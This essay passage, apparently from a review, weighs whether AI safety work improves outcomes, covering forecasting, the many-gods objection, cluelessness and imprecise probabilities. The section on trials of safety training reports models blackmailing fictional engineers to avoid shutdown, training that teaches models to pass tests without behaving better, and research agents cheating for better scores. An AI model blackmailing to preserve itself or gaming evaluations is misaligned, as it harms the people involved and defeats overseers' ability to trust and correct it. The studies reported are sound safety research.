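Researchers can at least check the participants' shorter-term forecasts. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025, and finds that experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, experts gave probabilities of 21, 25 and 44 per cent to the results that language models achieved on three benchmarks, while superforecasters gave 9, 7 and 20 per cent.

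Narayanan and Kapoor had written that if we trust either group about extinction, it should be the superforecasters. The benchmark results weaken that advice, since the experts gave each result at least twice the probability that the superforecasters did. But the results don't show that the experts are right about extinction, because a person can foresee that models will get better at mathematics without knowing whether those models will kill anybody.

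Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, defends numerical forecasts. She works for Metaculus, a forecasting site, and gives the example of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In the weeks before it happened, some newspaper reports were still predicting an invasion while others ruled it out. The Metaculus forecast rose from 34 per cent in mid-December 2021 to 70 per cent on 11 February 2022, about two weeks before the invasion. One success doesn't establish a track record, but it shows that a forecast can be useful without a large set of similar events to base it on.

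Hickman also argues that people can use numbers to find where they disagree. She imagines one person who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a million and another who puts it at 10 per cent. Both would raise their estimates if an AI-assisted cyberattack shut down the American power grid for a day. The first person gives such an attack a 1 per cent chance, and would raise the estimate to one in a thousand if it happened. The second already expects the attack, giving it an 80 per cent chance, and would go up only to 10.2 per cent.

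The first person's numbers are inconsistent, though. A 1 per cent chance of the attack and then a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe already give a combined chance of one in 100,000, which is ten times the original estimate. That person could consistently move to one in 10,000 at most. The mistake rather helps Hickman's case, because nobody could have caught it if the two people had said only "very unlikely" and "quite possible".

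Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the estimates are unreliable, their argument doesn't establish the symmetry that the many-gods objection depends on. An unreliable estimate of 3 per cent might be far too high or far too low, but that is no reason to think the opposite scenario is equally likely. They don't claim that it is. They use the argument to oppose restrictions on AI development, and they think such restrictions would probably increase the risk of extinction.

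One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay replied that uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restrictions would raise it. They could answer, as they say elsewhere in the essay, that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to limit other people's freedom. That is a reasonable objection to a proposed ban on open models, but a much weaker one to safety testing or research into training methods, which mostly don't limit anyone's freedom.

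Another reader pointed out that a government can't work out what a policy would achieve from the chance of extinction alone. We can compare a world that tries to deflect asteroids with one that doesn't, but a world without AI safety work is hard to describe, because companies already try to make their systems controllable in order to sell them. So even with a better estimate of the risk, we wouldn't know how much safety work changes it.

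### Trials of safety training

Researchers cannot test whether a safety method prevents extinction, but they can measure whether it makes a model behave better. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to correct a fault in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 that had been discovered a year earlier, when models from several companies blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. They tested whether the model would blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime.

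| Extra training | Share of tests in which the model misbehaved |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its values | About 3% |

A lower score could mean that the model has become better behaved, or only that it has learned what these tests look like. If both explanations predict the lower score equally well, the score is not evidence for one over the other. The second explanation is a real possibility, because Kutasov and colleagues found that training on cases similar to the tests didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. They call this kind of training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without removing much of it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained partly in this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in unfamiliar situations it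 misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

The researchers' best method trained the model on examples very different from the tests, in which a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice and the AI gives a careful answer. This training worked as well as the best training on temptations similar to the tests, with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model did better in a broader audit. Memorizing examples that hardly resemble the tests wouldn't help much, so the improvement is a good deal more likely if the model really has become better behaved than if it has only memorized answers. Sonnet 4's initial training also took place before the blackmail scenario was published, so the model couldn't have read about it, although it might still have noticed that the situation looked artificial.

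In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents invent the safety methods. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and worked on ten faults, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks, in small models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each fault, five agents spent up to 48 hours searching the literature and writing and testing training programs. They could see their scores on several benchmarks, but the researchers hid one further benchmark for each fault.

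Anthropic reports that the agents closed 26 to 96 per cent of the gap between the original score and a perfect one, depending on the fault. (Raising a score from 40 to 70 out of 100 would close half the gap.) The agents' best methods also beat proposals from experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their proposals after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

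The hidden benchmarks matter more for the many-gods objection. For all ten faults, the method that had scored highest on the visible benchmarks also improved the model's score on the hidden one. If each method had been equally likely to improve or worsen that score, the chance of all ten improving it would have been about 1 in 1,024. The ten results aren't fully independent, since the same kind of agent produced them all, but they are still hard to reconcile with the idea that safety training is as likely to worsen the fault it targets as to reduce it.

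As a side effect of the training, scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by about 10 to 12 points in half of them. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, but their check could miss a drop of around 10 points. They also warn that fixing one fault can worsen another. They therefore had Claude Sonnet 5 work on all ten faults together when it retrained an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, and they rejected methods that significantly worsened any of the faults. The retrained model scored 65 per cent in a simulated audit, against 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released.

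Some agents tried to cheat in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent reran the same method to try to get a luckier score. None of the winning methods came from cheating, but Chen and colleagues expect that an agent that tried harder to win could tamper with the scoring.

Anthropic produced both studies, and it has an interest in showing that its models can be made safe. The studies include awkward results, such as the training that improved only the test scores, so the company probably wouldn't have published the same encouraging story whatever the studies found. Independent trials would be better evidence.

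Neither study measures the overall effect on the risk of catastrophe. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvements last through lengthy further training, and their agents can't work on a fault that has no benchmark. They also suspect that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, because it is easier to get feedback on whether a model can do a task than on whether it is aligned. And cheaper safety training, like RLHF, could bring more powerful models sooner.

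### Does trying to make something safer usually work?

Supporters of work that nobody can test often rely on the claim that effort towards a goal usually advances it. A commenter on *Does this solve Pascal's Muggings?* illustrates this with an ordinary robbery, in which a man with a gun demands a wallet. He might intend to shoot only people who hand theirs over, but given what we know about robbers, handing it over is safer. The commenter thinks safety research is similarly more likely to make AI safer than less safe.

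Another commenter answered that anyone can claim to be making an effort. By the same reasoning, if someone refuses to give his wallet to "Trass, the Tin-and-Brass God of Mugging" and says he is doing it to prevent a catastrophe, his refusal probably does prevent one. The robbery example is convincing because we know something about robbers, not because the victim means well.

Aviation is a stronger example. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* reports that a jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flying hours, or on between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 typical flights. Airliners can fly and land on their remaining engine, and pilots practise for engine failure in simulators and plan for it before every take-off. Engine failure causes a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. On these figures, at least nine out of ten engine failures do not cause a fatal crash.

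Each precaution makes only a tiny difference on any given flight, and a pilot who skipped the planning would almost certainly land safely anyway. We still know that planning is more likely to prevent a crash than to cause one, because it is obvious how a second engine or a rehearsed procedure helps. The example is a reply to critics who think a small effect on the risk must be unpredictable.

Airlines also learn from a huge number of flights. When a precaution fails, investigators can usually find out why, and engineers can change it. Well-meant precautions have a worse record without that kind of feedback. For decades, many doctors advised parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts, partly for fear that a baby on its back would choke. It took careful comparisons of large numbers of babies to show that sleeping on the front made sudden infant death more likely. Deaths fell sharply after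 the advice changed in the early 1990s.

Precautions can also fail through risk compensation, in which people take more risks because they feel protected. An AI company might do this after a model passes a safety test. Risk compensation can make a precaution less useful without making it harmful.

AI safety work includes projects at both ends of this range. Researchers who train a model not to deceive people can test it the next day, try it in unfamiliar situations and start again if the training fails. Their position is fairly close to that of aviation. A company that speeds up because it fears a less careful rival has much less evidence to guide it, and its fear may be as mistaken as the one about the missile gap.

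## Can anyone tell whether safety work improves the far future?

Safety work could lower the chance of an AI catastrophe and still do harm overall, if the future it leads to is worse than the catastrophe. Brennan's virtuous crabs are a far-fetched example of this. Two other possibilities deserve more attention. An AI might end up with almost the right goals, or people might keep control of AI and use it cruelly.

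### Goals that are almost right

The AI that most people worry about is indifferent to us. It might kill everyone to get materials for some project, but it would have no reason to keep anybody alive and suffering. An AI that cares about people in slightly the wrong way might have such a reason. If its developers taught it to value human life but not whether that life is worth living, it could keep billions of people alive in misery. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, calls such outcomes near misses. He worries that alignment research makes them more likely, because an AI has to be close to aligned to fail in this way.

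A small accident at OpenAI in 2019 shows how this could happen. Researchers were training the language model GPT-2 to write text that people liked. While reorganizing the code, they accidentally reversed the sign of the reward, so the training favoured the text people liked least. Another part of the training still kept the text fluent. The raters had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write only that. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when the training had finished.

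A broken reward usually produces gibberish, which is harmless. This one produced fluent text that was as bad as possible by the raters' standards, because the training signal encoded those standards with the sign reversed. The accident hurt nobody, and anyone who read a few samples would have spotted it. OpenAI's researchers suggested that letting the raters halt the training could have prevented it. A sign error would be much more dangerous in a system that could stop people from correcting it.

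Even a small chance of a near miss can matter if the outcome is bad enough. The safety project in the earlier examples is worth 10 units because it moves a probability of 10 in a million from catastrophe to survival. Suppose a tenth of that probability goes to a near miss instead. The good future then contributes 9 units. If the near miss is as bad as the good future is good, it subtracts 1 unit and the project is worth 8. If it is a hundred times as bad, it subtracts 100 and the project is worth −91. The project's value is zero when the near miss is nine times as bad as the good future is good.

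Nobody knows what the true figure is in place of the tenth, and it surely differs between projects. Teaching an AI detailed human values may make a near miss more likely, while research on noticing errors and switching systems off should make both near misses and ordinary catastrophes rarer. So the fear of near misses is a better reason to favor some kinds of safety work than to abandon all of it.

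### People who stay in control

An AI that reliably does what its owners want could still be a disaster if the owners are cruel. Dictators have always died, and they have always needed soldiers and officials, who sometimes refuse orders. An obedient AI could replace the soldiers and keep enforcing a dictator's wishes after his death. This could happen without any technical mistake, and successful safety research might even help the dictator.

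People can also cause suffering without meaning to. *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025) points out that the best-known estimates of the far future's value count only human lives and assume those lives will be good on average. They leave out animals and any digital minds that can suffer. People already keep billions of animals in factory farms, mostly without thinking of themselves as cruel, and a civilization that spread through space might do something similar on a much larger scale.

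Some trends are hopeful, too. People live longer than they used to, far fewer children die of infectious diseases, and the philosopher Peter Singer argues that the circle of beings whose interests people take seriously has widened. Nobody knows whether any of this will continue for thousands of years. A fair comparison also has to include what a rogue AI would do with the same resources, because it might create suffering minds of its own.

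### More than one probability

Someone estimating the chance that human control turns out well may find 50 per cent no more justified than 40 or 70. Imprecise probabilities represent such beliefs with a set of probability assignments instead of a single one. In an example from *A note against the maximality rule* (2026), a person's probability that pausing AI would reduce existential risk is the whole range from 0.45 to 0.65. The person doesn't have to think that any number in the range is more likely to be right than another. Each assignment in the set is admissible, meaning that the person has no good reason to exclude it.

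Under the maximality rule, one act is better than another only if it has a higher expected value on *every* admissible probability assignment. If a pause is worth 10 units when it helps and −10 when it backfires, its expected value is −1 unit if the probability that it helps is 0.45, and 3 units if the probability is 0.65. With both probabilities admissible, neither pausing nor not pausing ranks above the other. If the probabilities ranged only from 0.55 to 0.65, the expected value would be between 1 and 3 units, and pausing would rank above not pausing. Imprecision prevents a ranking only when the expected values include both gains and losses.

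Mogensen (2020), in *Maximal cluelessness*, argues that this rule is plausible for cases of deep uncertainty, and that it conflicts with many of the priorities effective altruists recommend. The indirect effects of our actions are overwhelmingly important and very hard to work out, so the range of admissible values is likely to be wide. He concludes that we don't have a convincing decision theory that takes this uncertainty seriously, fits a concern for the far future, and still supports those priorities.

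### Futures nobody has thought of

In a 2025 essay series, Anthony DiGiovanni argues that the problem is worse than disagreement over probabilities, because we haven't thought of most of the futures that matter in any detail. He calls this unawareness. His argument is about impartial altruism, the aim of doing the most good for everyone, wherever and whenever they live.

The futures we do think about are vague. "A misaligned AI takes over" describes a huge number of possible worlds, some much worse than others, so we can't say how good or bad a takeover would be without knowing more about the world. Ten yes-or-no questions would divide that description into 1,024 narrower cases, and each would still leave out details that could change its value.

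The scenarios people have thought of are also a biased sample. People notice possibilities that interest them, that their friends discuss, or that make their own work look useful. Even if most of these scenarios favour safety work, the ones people have missed may not. DiGiovanni doesn't think we can assume that the biases cancel, because we have reasons to suspect biases in both directions and no good way to weigh them.

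Some historical examples are discouraging. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill imagine people in the Middle Ages who wanted to improve the far future. They might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by violence, because they couldn't foresee what science would do for later generations. In *AMA* (2026), an online session in which DiGiovanni answered questions about his essays, a participant noted that alchemists had developed gunpowder while looking for eternal life and presumably never imagined guns.

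DiGiovanni's suggestion for the clearest reversal was campaigning against beef. It may have looked obviously good for animals until people considered that diners might switch to chicken, which requires many more animals for the same amount of meat. A questioner named Ben objected that activists had been discussing this problem since about 2007, so they had misjudged a known risk instead of missing an unknown one. He also thought effective altruists were mostly refining ideas they already had in 2016. DiGiovanni replied that people can know about a risk too vaguely to give it enough weight. That is true, but it makes his claim hard to test, since almost any bad forecast could be attributed to vague knowledge.

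He doesn't think unawareness should trouble us in everyday life, where we have experience to draw on, as we don't with the far future. A sandwich could conceivably kill someone in a way nobody has imagined, but we have eaten many sandwiches and understand roughly what they do to people.

### A table of wild guesses

DiGiovanni applies his argument to research on AI control, which tries to stop an untrusted AI from doing damage even if its goals are bad. He assumes that the future will settle permanently into one of four broad outcomes. The research changes the probability of each, and the formula used earlier for safety projects gives its value. One set of inputs looks like this:

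| Outcome | Change in probability | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI in control | −0.020 | 0.7 | −0.0140 |
| Benevolent humans in control | +0.010 | 2.0 | +0.0200 |
| Malevolent humans in control | +0.001 | −0.2 | −0.0002 |
| Anything else | +0.009 | 0.0 | 0 |
| Total | 0 | | +0.0058 |

The research appears worthwhile. But if the value of benevolent human control is 0.2 instead of 2.0, its contribution falls to +0.0020 and the total becomes −0.0122. DiGiovanni calls the inputs wild guesses. A change of two percentage points would be huge for a single project, but dividing every change by a thousand wouldn't alter the sign of either total.

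A rogue AI could have a value of 0.7 and kind people only 0.2 because the values are meant to include the welfare of every being. The AI could score well by filling space with minds that enjoy their lives, while the people could score badly if they settled too early on a mistaken view of what is good.

With the other inputs unchanged, benevolent human control must be worth at least 1.42 for the research to break even, about twice the value of a rogue AI. The threshold is this high because only half the probability taken from the rogue AI goes to benevolent humans, and most of the rest goes to "anything else", which is worth nothing here. The result also depends heavily on the value of 0.7 assigned to a future run by a rogue AI. If that value were zero, the two totals would be +0.0198 and +0.0018, and the research would be worthwhile in both cases. Someone who is confident that a rogue AI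 would create nothing of value can therefore reject this example.

DiGiovanni has two more examples that don't depend on a high value for rogue AI. In one, a rogue AI is worth zero, but the research might backfire. If it lowers the chance of a rogue AI by 0.005, the total is +0.0005. If it raises the chance by 0.005 and makes "anything else" correspondingly less likely, the total is −0.0045. In the other example, the research always lowers the chance of a rogue AI by 0.002. The total is +0.0010 if all that probability goes to benevolent humans, but −0.0003 if four fifths of it goes to other outcomes. Those outcomes are slightly bad in this example, and might include a war fought with new weapons that rivalry between AI companies helped create.

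### Why this isn't cancellation

DiGiovanni's totals for the research are positive on some admissible assignments and negative on others, so he concludes that doing it and not doing it are incomparable rather than equally good. They would be equally good if the research's gains and losses cancelled exactly on every admissible assignment.

We can test whether the gains and losses cancel by supposing that the research has an extra benefit worth 0.001. If they did cancel, the total would now be +0.001 and we should do the research. But the totals of +0.0058 and −0.0122 become +0.0068 and −0.0112, so whether the total is positive still depends on which admissible assignment we use.

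DiGiovanni gives the example of the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, which nearly 34,000 people signed. Suppose the number rises to 40,000 and this is slight evidence for a pause. Someone who had thought a pause exactly as likely to help as to harm should now favour it, but someone who had no idea which was more likely should probably still have no idea.

DiGiovanni does accept cancellation when the evidence is truly symmetrical. In the *AMA* session, somebody posted a question on behalf of Anthropic's Claude about a coin drawn from an urn where each coin biased towards one side has a counterpart equally biased towards the other. DiGiovanni agrees that the chance of either side is 1/2. He thinks safety work is different because, as in Greaves's complex cases, we have reasons to expect the unknown effects to be lopsided, but those reasons conflict.

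DiGiovanni says nobody has a complete standard for which probability assignments belong in the admissible set. He suggests choosing probabilities in the usual way and, whenever the choice among several seems arbitrary, including them all. This is a weak point in his argument, because a single assignment that ranks two acts differently from the rest is enough to make them incomparable. A person who finds many choices arbitrary will give up on comparisons much sooner than one who doesn't, and neither can show that the other is mistaken.

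A critic of AI safety can't use DiGiovanni's argument to show that money for safety work should go to preventing pandemics or malaria instead. Those projects also affect the far future in ways that nobody has imagined, so by the same reasoning they are incomparable with safety work and with doing nothing. If DiGiovanni is right, the long-run case for every other cause has the same fault that the many-gods objection was meant to expose in the case for AI safety.

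### Acting on a best guess

Greaves and MacAskill discussed imprecise probabilities in their 2021 defence of longtermism, the view that the far future matters most when we decide what to do. They didn't think any reasonable set of probabilities would include one on which work to reduce AI risk saves "only 0.001 lives per $100 in expectation", or one life per $100,000. DiGiovanni replies that they underestimate how easily such work could backfire.

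An assignment on which the work does more harm than good is even more pessimistic than the one they reject, so they would have to rule out all such assignments too. Ruling them out is fairly plausible for training a model not to deceive people, at least over the next few decades. It is much less plausible for starting another company to race towards superintelligence, which some people also regard as safety work.

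Michael Dickens, who writes about effective altruism, makes a broader reply. He argues that if unawareness prevented us from comparing acts, we couldn't choose a sandwich either, since we don't know what we have overlooked about sandwiches. He says we rely on past experience in both cases, though it is a weaker guide to the far future. He places dice, next year's politics and the far future on one scale of predictability, and sees no reason to stop making estimates at any particular point on it. He also compares altruists with mathematicians, who often sense that a statement is true long before anyone can prove it.

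DiGiovanni accepts that the difference is one of degree, but he says our ignorance of the far future is large enough to change the verdict, while our ignorance of sandwiches isn't. There is some evidence that predictability declines steeply with time. *Axiological Cluelessness* cites Philip Tetlock, who studied political and economic forecasts for twenty years and found that experts' accuracy fell towards chance about five years ahead. Mathematicians develop their intuition by seeing which of their guesses turn out to be provable, but nobody has ever found out whether a guess about the next million years was right.

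Dickens also thinks that unknown effects cancel in expectation. He imagines that Alice has two hidden piles of heavy objects and asks him which weighs more. He would be surprised if they balanced exactly, but he sees nothing wrong with expecting them to balance on average. If Alice then shows him a pebble from the left pile, he thinks this is slight evidence that the left pile is heavier, because she was more likely to pick from a pile with more in it.

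The example is reasonable, but it resembles the urn more than AI. Dickens knows almost nothing about either pile, so left and right are nearly interchangeable. With safety work, people have substantial reasons to expect it to help and substantial but quite different reasons to expect it to do harm. A commenter proposed a better test, in which someone already has strong conflicting evidence about the piles and then learns that a light wind is blowing dust from one onto the other. Dickens's approach implies that the dust should decide the answer, which is hard to believe unless the earlier evidence balanced exactly.

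### The competition of 2026

In August 2026, the Effective Altruism Forum held a competition for the best criticism of DiGiovanni's argument. It attracted 76 essays (Aldred and Tremlett 2026, *Results*). Elliott Thornley won the first prize of $2,500, and Magnus Vinding and a writer called "Impartial Partially" shared second place. The judges declined to award a further prize of up to $50,000 and said the essays hadn't significantly changed their minds. The judges were Mogensen, DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton, who has worked with DiGiovanni on related questions. Their verdict is therefore better evidence of what they found interesting than of whether the argument withstands the criticism.

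Thornley's *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions* argues that imprecise probabilities rule out more acts than DiGiovanni thinks. Suppose there are two admissible assignments and three acts:

| Act | Value on the first assignment | Value on the second |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 100 |
| C | 40 | 40 |
| Toss a coin to choose A or B | 50 | 50 |

C is never the best of the first three acts. Tossing a coin between A and B has a higher expected value than C on both assignments, so we are justified in preferring the coin toss to C. If real decisions have this structure, DiGiovanni is wrong that we can never justifiably prefer one act to another.

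The result is clever but doesn't help much with AI safety, because it gives no reason to choose A over B. Thornley suggests choosing an act that is uniquely best on at least one admissible assignment. Clifton objects that such an act could be terrible on the others. For instance, staying at a fairly responsible AI company might be best on one assignment, while leaving to campaign for a pause is best on another. A commenter who appears to be Thornley also concedes that one of Thornley's practical tests for ruling out acts doesn't work as stated.

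Vinding attacks the maximality rule in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*. If an act's admissible values run from 0.01 to 3, the rule says that it is better than doing nothing. If they run from −0.01 to 3, the rule says that the two are incomparable, although hardly anything has changed. Vinding would rather say how strongly the values favour one act. One formula he offers, without insisting on it, is

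degree of preference = (difference between the midpoints) / (sum of the half-widths)

The midpoint and half-width for doing nothing are both zero, so the first range gives a degree of about 1.007 and the second about 0.993. That is a more sensible difference for such a small change. The pause worth between −1 and 3 units has a midpoint of 1 and a half-width of 2, so its degree is 0.5.

Clifton doubts that this helps in practice, because the ends of the range are so vague. With only DiGiovanni's first two totals, +0.0058 and −0.0122, the formula gives −0.36, which counts against the research. A somewhat less pessimistic lower figure of −0.0022 would give +0.45. Vinding's formula avoids the sudden jump, but we still need to know which guesses to put into it.

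Two of the shortlisted essays suggest that DiGiovanni gives up on comparisons too early. In *The Train to Arbitraryland*, Jim Buhler starts with an idealized button that is certain to cause a catastrophe, where the comparison is easy. He then gradually adds uncertainty and possible side effects to find where a justified preference becomes arbitrary. Buhler doesn't claim to have found a real decision where a preference is justified, but nobody has shown that none exists. In *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, Ben West argues that he often has the relevant facts already but hasn't worked out what follows from them. When an argument surprises him, he concludes that his earlier estimate was unfinished, but he doesn't see this as a reason to stop making estimates.

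### A wager against cluelessness

Toby Crisford considers a more practical reply in *A case for ignoring unawareness*. If DiGiovanni is right, we have no good reason to choose one act over another, so we lose nothing by assuming he is wrong. A commenter on DiGiovanni's 2026 summary of his argument says this reasoning works for any probability that DiGiovanni is right, even 100 per cent.

This is a version of Pascal's wager. The choice matters in one case and not in the other, so the first case decides, however improbable it is. Like the wager, the argument leaves something out of the second case. DiGiovanni explains in his summary that his argument applies only to impartial altruism and other very far-reaching values. People also have reasons to be honest and compassionate, and those reasons don't disappear if nobody can predict the far future. If DiGiovanni is right, someone who neglects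 a sick friend to work on a highly uncertain plan for the next million years may lose something important.

The reply works better for a researcher who enjoys safety work, harms nobody by doing it and has no more pressing duties. That researcher can reasonably carry on in the hope that it does some good.

### Does a shorter horizon help?

In an essay for EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026), the blogger titotal imagines Doug, a man who has never heard of fish. Doug sees four green fish and one red one in a friend's tank, and his friends ask whether green fish outnumber red ones in the whole ocean. He can learn very little about this from the tank, because the owner may have picked the fish for their colour, or the shop may have stocked whatever was cheap. Titotal compares Doug to a rich man who wants to found a safety-focused AI company. A think tank describes five possible futures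 for him, and the company does good in four of them. Like the fish in the tank, those five futures are not a random sample.

Small changes to the story would make the tank informative. If somebody had chosen the five fish at random from the ocean, green would probably be more common there. Titotal puts the chance at 97 per cent, but it is about 89 per cent if every proportion of green was equally likely beforehand. If the ocean held only 20 other fish, each equally likely to be red or green, there would be about a 75 per cent chance that green fish outnumbered red ones when the tank was included. Doug would also have a reason to expect more green fish, whatever was in the tank, if he learned that red scales take more energy to grow.

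Titotal thinks short-term projects are like these easier versions. Researchers understand how a malaria vaccine works, and they can try it in a few villages and expect similar results in others. He sees no comparable trial or understanding for the next million years, so he keeps the short-term aims and gives up the long-term ones.

That could still leave a good deal of AI safety work. *Axiological Cluelessness* considers what follows if we know nothing about the far future's value. It applies the principle of indifference, so good and bad futures cancel and the far future's expected value is zero. Preventing extinction is then worth roughly the number of deaths it prevents, multiplied by the reduction in risk. The paper finds that, on these assumptions, reducing existential risk is less cost-effective than some global health charities.

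The comparison depends on how much the money reduces the risk. Suppose a $100 million programme lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe this century by 1 in 100,000. If the catastrophe would kill 8 billion people, the programme saves 80,000 lives in expectation, at $1,250 each. A health charity that saves a life for $5,000 is then a worse use of the money. But if the programme lowers the chance by only 1 in a million, each life costs $12,500 and the charity is the better use.

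DiGiovanni would object to simply setting the far future's value to zero. Suppose its admissible values run from a loss equivalent to 10 million lives to an equally large gain. Adding the programme's 80,000 lives gives a range from −9.92 million to +10.08 million, so the programme is still incomparable with doing nothing. The same is true of malaria nets. Even a slight lean towards good or bad futures would also undo the paper's cancellation, because the stakes are so large.

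A commenter on titotal's essay made the related objection that being clueless about long-term effects doesn't by itself entitle us to ignore them, so titotal needs a principle that does. One candidate is bracketing, the principle that we should base decisions on the consequences we aren't clueless about. *Impartial Partially* defends a version in which we ask whether an act is better or worse for each person, and leave out everyone for whom we can't tell. A bed net clearly benefits a child who would otherwise die of malaria, but we can't tell whether it is better or worse for most people in the year 3000.

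DiGiovanni found this fairly persuasive, but he doubts that it settles real choices. A donation may be good for some people in the far future and bad for others, which would leave us clueless about the balance again. Mogensen raises the problem of how to identify people. Suppose a charity replaces one lottery with another that has the same ticket holders and a slightly larger prize. No ticket holder has a worse chance than before. But the person who would have won the first lottery will almost certainly lose the second, so the change is bad for somebody if we can identify people by that description.

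A simpler reason to use a short horizon is that many people care most about those who are alive now or soon will be. A government doesn't need to know what the universe will be like in a million years before it protects its citizens from a war. Someone with this outlook can reject DiGiovanni's starting point without finding a mistake in his argument, but an impartial altruist can't.

A short horizon makes it easier to judge whether safety work helps or harms, because researchers can get at least some evidence about whether a method makes present systems safer. Safety work could still backfire within that horizon, since a race or a careless test could kill people this century. A short horizon also leaves out part of the problem of reversed value, because with a cut-off in 2100, a permanent tyranny that began in 2090 would count as only ten bad years.
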